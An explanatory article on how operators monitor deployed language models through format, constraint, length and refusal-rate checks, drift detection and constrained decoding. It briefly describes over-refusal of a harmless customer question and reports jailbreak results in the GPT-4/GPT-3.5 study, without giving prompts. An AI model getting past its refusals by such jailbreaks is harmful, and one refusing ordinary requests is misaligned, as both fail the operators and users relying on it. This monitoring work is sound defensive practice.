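# Response-consistency checks for deployed language models: format, system-prompt constraints, length and refusal rate

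## What operators check in a model's replies

A response-consistency check tests whether a language model's replies, individually or together, match what the operator of an application expects. The operator is the company or developer that runs the application, often using another company's model. Operators check whether each reply has the expected structure, follows their rules and is a normal length, and whether the model declines requests about as often as before. They don't need a correct answer to compare the replies with.

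*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that few organisations have reliable ways of assessing output quality in production beyond error rates and response times. A model can wrongly promise a customer money without affecting either measure, as long as the reply arrives quickly and without an error code.

### How a deployed assistant is put together

When a customer asks an online shop's support assistant about order 48213, the shop's software puts a system prompt before the question. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the customer normally never sees it. The software may also add the order's record from a database. The model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, then generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The shop's software reads the reply and acts on it.

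The system prompt in this example tells the model to discuss only orders, never to promise refunds and to keep its answer under 120 words. It also tells the model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. The field "answer" holds the text for the customer, "order_id" tells the software which record to open, and "escalate" is true or false, where true hands the conversation to an employee. A satisfactory reply looks like this:

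```json
{"answer": "Your order left our warehouse on Monday and should arrive on Thursday.",
 "order_id": "48213", "escalate": false}
```

Real system prompts resemble this one in kind, though most are far longer. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorted the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by function. About 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols, 12% format and style, and 5% safety policy. Of 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 468 dealt with formatting and 56 with harmful content. Most of these prompts are unverified leaks, and the sorting program got only 35 of 48 sampled passages right, so the shares are rough. Even so, far more of the text concerns form and procedure than safety, and form and procedure are what software can most easily check.

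A customer may ask for something that the system prompt forbids. Model developers publish rules for such conflicts. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that determines which instructions apply. The model may still follow the wrong instruction, and the operator wants to know when it does.

### Why the operator has no answer key

The shop cannot write out the correct replies in advance, because it doesn't know what customers will ask and a good answer can be worded in many ways. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects such complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants named the lack of verified correct answers as a barrier. According to the papers, such answers often come late, cost too much or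 never come. For example, the shop may not learn that a reply gave the wrong delivery date until the customer complains a week later, and it may never learn if the customer doesn't complain.

An earlier reply is also a poor reference for checking a new one, because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. In *RAW*, a study of refusals in public chat logs, Kireyev (2026) found the same prompt, word for word, in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused it nine times and answered it once.

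Most operators also cannot look inside the model. They use it through a provider's fixed interface and see only its inputs and outputs. A Nebius Academy course on production monitoring lists methods that can be used when no correct answers are available, including format checks, simple text statistics such as length, and judge models, which are language models that label another model's replies.

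### The four checks, on one assistant

The format check compares a reply with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that the reply must have. This reply fails it:

```text
Sure! Here is the status of your order:
{"answer": "It should arrive on Thursday.", "order_id": "48213"}
```

The greeting is not JSON, and "escalate" is missing. A person would understand the reply, but the shop's software would stop with an error. Operators can prevent many such faults with constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to any next token that would break the format. Neither JSON validation nor constrained decoding checks meaning. *Output Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection*, an online catalogue of checks that detect when a user's text has overridden the operator's instructions, notes that JSON validation covers syntax and may miss subtle changes in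 content.

The next reply has flawless JSON and a 13-word answer, and it could cost the shop money:

```json
{"answer": "I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you in full today.",
 "order_id": "48213", "escalate": false}
```

A constraint violation is a reply that breaks a rule in the system prompt, such as one that promises a refund when the prompt forbids it. A search for the word "refund" can catch this, but it would also flag "I can't promise a refund, but a colleague will look at your case" and miss "you'll have your money back by tonight". Rules about meaning therefore usually need a judge model, which also makes mistakes. The rules themselves can also be a problem. Patsakis and colleagues found both instructions to be brief and instructions to be thorough in 286 of their 407 prompts. These need not contradict each other, since they may apply to different tasks, but a judge model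 has to determine which instruction applies to which task.

For the length check, suppose the model gives the delivery date and then recites the shop's whole returns policy:

```json
{"answer": "Your order should arrive on Thursday. Our returns policy is as follows. [300 more words]",
 "order_id": "48213", "escalate": false}
```

Counting words catches replies that exceed the 120-word ceiling, but it misses replies that are abnormally short, such as one that has plainly broken off after the single word "Your". The catalogue suggests predicting a normal length range from each prompt, but warns that legitimate replies vary widely in length.

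The last example answers the same harmless question about a parcel:

```json
{"answer": "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request.",
 "order_id": "48213", "escalate": false}
```

The reply passes the other three checks, but it is a refusal. A refusal is a reply, or an error returned in its place, that declines all or part of a request on policy or safety grounds. This one is also an over-refusal because the request was harmless. The same reply would have been right if the customer had asked for a stranger's home address. The shop therefore can't learn much from one refusal without reading the request. Operators track the refusal rate, which is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests over a stated set and period.

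Counting refusals takes care because software must recognise them by typical phrases or with a judge model, and some contain no apology. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API ends a reply with the stop reason "refusal" when a safety classifier intervenes. If that happens partway through a JSON reply, the operator's software receives incomplete JSON. An operator who logs only parsing errors will then count the refusal as a format error.

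A reply can pass all four checks and still be false. For example, a reply saying that a lost parcel "should arrive on Thursday" can have the right fields, follow the system prompt, stay within the length limit and not count as a refusal.

### Blocking one reply, or noticing a change in thousands

Format, constraint and length checks can run on a single reply before the customer sees it. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives a compact notation for this. For an input *x* and a reply *y*, each rule *k* is a function *H*ₖ(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 if the reply breaks the rule and 0 if it does not; *H* equals 1 if the reply breaks any of them. A separate function *A*(*x*, *y*) equals 1 if the system lets the reply through. The customer's experience depends on the share of bad replies among those that get through:

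P(*H* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies promise refunds. A judge model catches 40 of them and wrongly blocks 10 good replies. Customers receive the other 950 replies, including the 10 refund promises the judge missed, so the share of replies promising refunds falls from 5% to about 1%.

The software can then reject a blocked reply, repair it or ask the model again. The catalogue's sample code requests up to three new replies and then stops. Whether retrying works depends on the input. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a rule, all three will fail about once in 8,000 cases. If the chance is 90%, all three will fail in 73% of cases. Mohandas similarly separates inputs that can meet a risk limit from those that cannot, and treats giving no answer as the correct result for the latter.

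The refusal rate is a property of many replies, and so is the distribution of lengths. Suppose the shop's median answer grows from 45 words to 80 over a week. Every reply may still be under 120 words, so the length check on single replies stays silent, yet something has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" Each interaction yields a score *Z*, for instance 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Software computes a running statistic *W* from the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first time *τ* when it passes a threshold *b*:

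*τ* = inf{*t* ≥ 1 : *W*ₜ(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*}

Raising the threshold *b* reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. To set it, operators need to know how the score normally behaves. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops identified baselines and thresholds for deviation as a gap in current practice.

Such an alarm cannot block the replies that trigger it, because they have already reached their readers, and each reply may be fine on its own. It also doesn't show what caused the change, so somebody has to investigate. The possible causes Xie lists are changes in users' prompts, the model, the documents the system retrieves and the policy that governs refusals.

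### What a fall in refusals might mean

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If enough jailbreaks succeed and nothing else changes, the refusal rate falls.

Some security vendors advise operators to watch for falling refusal rates. LLM Armor's *LLM Jailbreak Detection* calls a sudden drop in one user's or one session's refusal rate a reliable signal that a jailbreak may be succeeding, and gives the example of a user who goes from 10 refusals in 100 requests to none in 50. "Reliable" is a strong word for a signal that depends on how many refusals there were before the drop and on nothing else having changed in the meantime.

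A user who resends a refused prompt may also get an answer by chance, as the prompt with nine refusals and one answer shows. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

### Rare faults and false alarms

If a check makes mistakes, the share of its flags that are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the fault is in ordinary traffic. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 100,000 replies, of which 50 are bad, and a check has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags one good reply in a hundred. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms from the 99,950 good replies. Even if it also catches all 50 bad replies, only one flag in 21 is correct. An employee who spends two minutes on each flag needs 35 hours to review them all.

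Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and one flag in three would be real. Some tasks allow a rate that low. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports a jailbreak detector that, with weekly retraining, missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Flags are also more reliable when faults are more common. If 5,000 of 100,000 replies were bad, even a check with a 1% false positive rate would be right about 84% of the time when it flagged a reply, if it caught all the bad ones.

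The four checks differ considerably in reliability. A parser can check whether a reply is valid JSON with almost no errors, so the shop can let it block replies without supervision. A judge model that looks for refund promises can make mistakes, but how much they matter depends on what happens to flagged replies. A thousand needless retries add a thousand model calls, which a shop of this size would hardly notice, whereas a thousand needless human reviews take up most of a working week. A check that raises too many false alarms for human review may therefore still work very well for triggering retries.

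### Live traffic and fixed probe sets

If an alarm's scores come from real users' requests, a change in those requests can look like a change in the model. Kireyev tracked one pinned version of GPT-4 Turbo in conversations whose prompts a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Its refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev's statistical model predicted refusals from each prompt's content and risk score, and adding the date barely improved it. The likeliest explanation is that users had begun to ask for different things, which an operator could not have seen from the monthly rate alone.

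Refusal rates can also change when the model version changes. Among prompts in the highest band of risk scores, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. The comparison is loose because the prompts in the band were not identical across versions. Still, an operator who moved from the November version to the January one could have seen refusals of such prompts drop by more than a third without any attack.

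A fixed probe set is an unchanging list of test requests that the operator sends repeatedly, so that a change in the results cannot come from a change in users. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses this design to count refusals over time. Every night, the shop might send 150 ordinary questions about orders and 50 requests that the assistant ought to decline. If the assistant declined 48 of those 50 last week and declines 30 tonight, the model, the system prompt or the provider's filters have changed. The shop should send each request several times a night, because if the model refuses a prompt nine times in ten, a single nightly test will wrongly suggest a change about one night in ten.

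A jailbreak that a customer discovers does not change the nightly probe results, because the attack appears only in live traffic. Any effect it has on measurements there is mixed with the effects of everything else customers do. Suppose the shop normally receives 1,000 requests a day and the assistant refuses 20 of them. If a sale brings in another 1,000 questions, all about delivery dates, and the assistant still refuses 20, the refusal rate falls from 2% to 1% even though the assistant has not changed.

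## GPT-4 between March and June 2023: format, length and refusals measured together

In the example of the shop's sale, the customers' questions changed while the model stayed the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) instead compares two versions of GPT-4 on the same questions.

At the time, OpenAI offered March 2023 and June 2023 versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API, the interface that software uses to call a model. The researchers sent the same questions to both versions of each model, without a system prompt of their own. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.1. This removed most of the randomness, but two runs of the March GPT-3.5 still disagreed on 2.8% of the answers to an opinion survey, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

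Those two percentages show roughly how much difference to expect when nothing has changed, and few studies report similar figures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this study and several later ones on changing models, and notes that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

| Result | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
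|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code accepted exactly as sent | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Prime-number questions answered correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered, asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered, under a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

### Working code that failed the format check

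For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. The prompt asked for only the code. The researchers submitted each reply unaltered to the judge, which accepted it if it was valid Python and passed the tests. The judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 replies in March and 5 in June.

The June version had put code fences around its programs, which are lines of three backticks that tell a chat window to display the text between them as code. Backticks are not valid Python at that position, so the judge rejected the reply. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the judge accepted 35 of the June programs, nine more than in March. A gain of nine on 50 problems could be partly luck, but the fall from 52% to 10% clearly did not mean that the programs had become much worse.

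A format alarm would have been justified, since any software that ran these replies directly would have stopped working. But it would have been a poor guide to the quality of the code. An operator who took it as a sign of worse programming might have returned to the March version, when a line of code to strip the fences would have solved the problem. The same mistake is possible without any update. In March, more than half of GPT-3.5's working programs were counted as failures only because of the extra text, so its 22% success rate could be misread as a sign of weak programming.

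The same update also fixed a formatting problem in another application. The researchers tested the models in an agent, built with the software framework LangChain, that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. GPT-4's answers exactly matched the reference answer in 1.2% of cases in March and 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer but omitted the action label that LangChain expected before the text, so LangChain returned a parsing error. After the update, an operator running both applications would have seen format errors rise sharply in one and probably fall in the other.

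Newer models have similar faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compares several versions of Anthropic's Claude in a small manual trial. It reports cases where a model added explanatory text around code despite a code-only rule, answered a Python request in JavaScript, or wrapped its output in extra fields.

### From 638 characters to four

The prime-number prompt included the instruction to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's average reply fell from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". On a harder counting task, the average fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0. A length alarm would have caught a change this large on the first day, without anyone checking whether the answers were correct.

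In this case the short replies also violated a constraint, because the June model had stopped writing out the steps it was prompted to write. In March, prompting for those steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on primes from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made practically no difference.

Length tracked accuracy much less closely on other tasks. GPT-4's replies to questions from the US medical licensing exam also became much shorter, but its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%. Its replies in the LangChain test became shorter too, while its performance improved greatly. GPT-3.5's replies to the counting task grew by more than 60% and its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, though some replies now reached the maximum length before giving an answer.

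### Refusals, with and without a jailbreak

For the refusal test, the researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. If the questions are representative of sensitive questions in general, a difference of six or more would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence of a change. GPT-4's drop is too large to be explained by chance.

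GPT-4's refusals also became shorter. In March it might explain in a whole paragraph why it would not help, whereas in June it gave a one-line apology. Because of this and the lower number of answers, the average reply to the sensitive questions fell from more than 600 characters to about 140. A length alarm and a refusal alarm would both have gone off, and an operator could easily have mistaken them for two separate faults. Software that recognises refusals by their wording could also have miscounted them, because GPT-4 no longer used the March wording.

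The largest change in refusals was on opinion questions, not dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. That may be sensible for a chatbot, but it would have made GPT-4 unsuitable for simulating survey respondents. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly everything, so measuring only its refusal rate would have missed that 27% of its answers were different in June, far more than the 2.8% and 7.0% that differed between repeated runs.

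The researchers then asked the 100 sensitive questions again under a widely known jailbreak. The March version of GPT-3.5 had answered only two of the plain questions, the fewest of the four models, but it answered all 100 under the jailbreak. The March version of GPT-4 went from 21 answers to 78. Refusals of plain questions were therefore a poor guide to which of these two models was safer under this jailbreak.

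If the shop's nightly probe set words all 50 requests that the assistant should decline plainly, the assistant could decline every one and still answer a customer who uses a jailbreak. Adding jailbroken versions of the same requests would reveal this weakness, at least for the jailbreaks included. GPT-4's improvement from 78 answers to 31 is weak evidence that it resists other attacks, because the test used only one jailbreak and OpenAI may have trained the June version specifically against it.

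### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' view that the first version of the paper, published in July 2023, proved GPT-4 had deteriorated. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Developers create most capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. They then regularly adjust behaviour with fine-tuning, which is cheaper. A model that adds code fences or stops showing its working has changed its behaviour, but it may still have all its earlier capabilities.

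They also objected that the first version had not checked whether the code was correct ignoring the extra text, and that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When the two critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In the March replies they read, the model listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. They judged all four models equally bad at the task.

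The revised paper answers both objections. It adds the test with the extra text removed and mixes 500 primes with 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the detailed results support the critics' account of the June version. That version called nearly every number composite, so it was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. Its overall score therefore depends almost entirely on the proportion of primes in the test.

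The March version is harder to judge because the two sets of composites differ greatly. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Writing out the first steps of a primality check is enough to get those right, and the March model did write them out. The model may well have been better at easy composites and no better than guessing at hard ones, in which case both results are correct.

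In October 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour in response to certain prompts. The paper had not really claimed otherwise. James Zou, one of its three authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether the models are getting better or worse. In Fortune (2023) he said the main message was that such drifts happen and need continuous monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that drift is a practical problem, because an application can break when a model's behaviour changes, even if a new prompt would bring the old behaviour back.

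### Updates under an unchanged name

The two GPT-4 versions had different names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, so the experiment did not show OpenAI secretly changing a model. But operators could also call the model simply "gpt-4", and OpenAI announced on 13 June, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), that this name would switch to the new version on 27 June. An operator who used the short name and missed the notice would have got the code fences, the short replies and the extra refusals all at once, without changing the application.

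Operators could not have learned from the notice that code would now arrive in fences. The developer Simon Willison asked at the time how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways every few months, though he doubted the claims of decline (Willison, 2023). On 20 July OpenAI acknowledged that some tasks may get worse with a new version. It advised operators to pin the version by calling it by its dated name, and promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. It also extended support for the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

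Pinning the model version would have prevented the 2023 surprises while the old version remained available. Later evidence on how far operators can rely on fixed names is mixed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Four models were tested in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and one was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had the same name but a significantly different pattern of bias, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Providers' documents gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

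Refusals can also change in this way. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model, tested under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, began to refuse two veterinary questions between June and August. Two questions are very little evidence, and the cause is unknown. Still, an operator who counted refusals would have seen an increase even though the model name, prompt and questions were the same.

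### Watching the probabilities of one token

Repeating a study like Chen and colleagues' every hour would detect many such changes, but it would cost too much. An attempt to run a set of standard tests on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions that attempt and presents a far cheaper method, which is to send the model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply.

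The token itself hardly matters. Before choosing it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these numbers a little. Unfortunately they also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and on different chips. The method therefore compares averages. In the laboratory tests, the researchers took ten readings before and ten after a possible change, calculated each token's average log probability in both groups, and then averaged the absolute differences over all *n* tokens:

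*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ(before) − *a*ᵢ(after)|

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and their probabilities change from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%. The natural logarithms change by 0.29 and 0.69, so *S*, the average of the two, is 0.49. To check whether this exceeds ordinary fluctuation, software shuffles the 20 readings into two random groups many times and calculates *S* for each shuffle. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as high as the real one, the model has probably changed.

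The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies, added random noise to others, and removed some of the weights from the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
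|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is small, and the margins of error overlap, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

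Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or fewer than one per endpoint per year. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is consistent with the company's 2023 promise, though one was in OpenAI's GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. Of the 37, 34 concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two said they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The true number may be higher, because the researchers flagged only large shifts, with *S* above 1, to avoid false alarms.

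The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter did. A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a slight change to its weights is enough to make it return only one of them. This approach reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

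Neither method shows which behaviour has changed. New chips and a new refusal policy may trigger the same alarm, and the response to the letter "x" doesn't show whether the model now puts its code in fences. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the generated text, such as vocabulary and emotional tone. This can show that a model's style has changed, but the study generated between 1,200 and 2,000 texts of each kind per model. An operator with a one-token alarm could run a larger probe set only after the alarm goes off, to find out what changed.

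The operator would still need to send some refusal probes regularly, because some providers block requests with a safety filter that is separate from the model. If a provider makes that filter stricter, customers will receive more refusals, but the model's probabilities after "x" won't change.

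## Structured Outputs: making a reply fit a schema

The coding prompt in the 2023 experiment specified bare code, but the June version of GPT-4 added code fences. In August 2024 OpenAI added Structured Outputs to its API, which makes replies fit a schema supplied by the operator. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand schemas, matched it 93% of the time, and the same model with constrained decoding reached 100%.

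Willison pointed out in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that when OpenAI released Structured Outputs, open-source tools could already guarantee a format for open-weight models, while OpenAI's earlier JSON options usually worked but came without a guarantee. Anthropic later released structured outputs as a public beta in November 2025 and made them generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

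### Asking, checking and constraining

The shop can get JSON from its assistant in three ways. The simplest is to describe the format in the system prompt, which works well with some models and badly with others. In *ATLAS-RTC*, Cruz (2026) gave a small Qwen model deliberately vague requests for JSON, and only 56.7% of its first attempts fitted the schema. Many failures came from Markdown formatting around the JSON, much like GPT-4's code fences. When the model had to write calls to simulated tools, 28.3% of first attempts succeeded, and none of the calls to the search tool did. This was a small test of a single model, but the faults are familiar.

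The shop can also check each reply against the schema and ask again if it fails. If 4% of attempts fail, independently of one another, then 4,000 of 100,000 replies fail at first, 160 still fail after one retry, and about six, or 0.0064%, after two. The retries add only 4,160 model calls. But repeated failures on the same prompt are rarely independent, because the cause often lies in the prompt, the schema or the model, and a retry changes none of these. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 failures come from requests that fail every time, and only 1,000 happen by chance. After two retries, about 3,000 replies still fail, nearly 500 times as many as if all failures were independent.

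The second case is realistic for small models. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) repeated failing tasks at three temperatures, with three samples each, and the failures persisted. For example, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers. An operator can tell which case applies by logging the share of first retries that succeed, which would be 96% if failures were independent and about 25% in the second case. If the share is low, the retry should differ from the first attempt, for instance by including the parser's error message.

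Constrained decoding prevents the format error instead of repairing it.

### The "escalate" field, one token at a time

Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the reply. As the model writes, the software tracks the grammar state, the current position in the structure. At the beginning, the only legal text is an opening brace, perhaps with blank space, so a reply cannot start with "Sure! Here is the status of your order". After the order number, a closing brace is illegal because the "escalate" field is missing.

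Suppose a customer has complained for the third time about a lost parcel, and the model has written this much:

```text
{"answer": "I'm sorry that your parcel is still missing.",
 "order_id": "48213", "escalate":
```

The grammar state now calls for true or false, so the software builds a mask *m*, which is 1 for legal tokens and 0 for all others. It multiplies the model's probability for each token by the mask and divides by *Z*, the total probability of the legal tokens, so that the results add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this step in essentially the following form:

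*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) × *m*(*s*) / *Z*

With made-up probabilities, and treating each value as one token, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Before | Mask | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | 36% | 1 | 60% |
| "yes" | 35% | 0 | 0% |
| true | 24% | 1 | 40% |
| Everything else | 5% | 0 | 0% |

Here *Z* is 36% + 24% = 60%. The software then draws a token from the last column. If it draws "false", the grammar state advances to one that allows only the closing brace, and the reply ends after that.

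Masking can also change which answer is more likely. Before masking, the model had a 59% chance of handing the customer over to an employee, split between true and "yes". Afterwards the chance is 40%, because the mask removed "yes" for its spelling and the remaining probabilities favour "false". In a hypothetical example from *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a model is about to write "89,000", the mask blocks the comma, and the model continues to "890000", ten times the intended number.

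It still makes sense to describe the required format in the prompt, because the model will then assign little probability to "yes" in the first place. Anthropic's API automatically adds such a description to the system prompt.

### Which schemas the software can enforce

OpenAI's 100% figure applies to schemas its API accepts. To see how many real schemas that includes, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 from sources such as GitHub and the Washington Post. They tested OpenAI's and Google's services and four open-source tools. For the open-source tools, they used a small Llama model with two examples in the prompt and counted a schema as covered if the model's single reply was valid. They also ran the same model without constraining its output.

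| Schemas | Llama, prompt only | Llama with the tool Guidance | Accepted by OpenAI | Valid replies among those OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service ran a different model, so its columns are not directly comparable with the Llama ones. Still, its high success rate clearly depended on rejecting most of the complicated schemas. This hardly matters for the shop, because its schema has only three fields, and the researchers excluded GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields from their experiments as too easy.

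A tool can also accept a schema and then fail to enforce part of it. Geng and colleagues ran the open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 feature categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 of them, while Guidance did so in only one. The researchers published the benchmark through the Guidance project, so an independent check of the ranking would be useful. XGrammar did have a perfect score on the simpler schemas in Chavan's 2026 test.

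Constrained decoding can be fast. When the schema allows only one continuation, as in the middle of a field name, software can insert the text without running the model. Guidance does this, which cut the typical time per token on the function-call schemas from about 15 milliseconds to 6.

The acceptance figures date from January 2025, and the rules have changed since. The current rules are in the companies' developer guides, OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

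| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fields not in the schema | Impossible | Impossible |
| Optional fields | Only as required fields that may be null | Up to 24 |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Enforced, except in fine-tuned models | Not enforced during generation |
| Schemas that contain themselves, such as menus within menus | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Sign of a safety refusal | A separate "refusal" field | The stop reason "refusal" |

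Anthropic combines all three methods to handle number limits. If a field has a minimum of 100, the company's software library removes the minimum from the schema and mentions it in the field's description, which the model reads. Constrained decoding then ensures that the value is a number, and some versions of the library check afterwards that it is at least 100.

OpenAI's guide lists not having to validate the format as a benefit for developers. Skipping validation would save very little, since parsing a short reply takes almost no time, and it could let real faults through. Anthropic warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitals, without any error. If the shop's list contained "Late delivery", the reply might contain "Late Delivery", and an exact comparison would fail. A provider can also change which schemas it accepts. One thread on OpenAI's community forum,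 active in October 2026, contains complaints that previously valid schemas were being rejected without notice.

### Valid replies with wrong contents

Chavan tested the format of replies separately from their contents. Five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each did 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, each model gave 11 to 14 valid replies. With either of two constrained-decoding tools, all 14 were valid. The contents often improved too. Two models had written prices as text, and when they had to write numbers instead, they got every value on the receipt right.

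Other mistakes still fit the schema. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever called the search. Its reply was valid because the schema required only at least one call. Another model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The shop's schema has the same gap, since it accepts a single space as an "answer".

Larger models also return valid replies with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. Every model received the material as text, so mistakes in the models' own image or speech recognition could not explain the errors. The top model overall, GPT-5.4, matched the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its individual values were right, and fewer than half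 of its replies were entirely right. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right for Wikipedia, 67.2% for the documents and 23.7% for the meetings.

The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American", and counted the right items as wrong if they were in the wrong order, so the true error rates are somewhat lower. The researchers' company also had a model in the ranking, in sixth place. Neither point comes close to accounting for the gap of almost 20 percentage points between the rate of valid replies and the rate of correct values.

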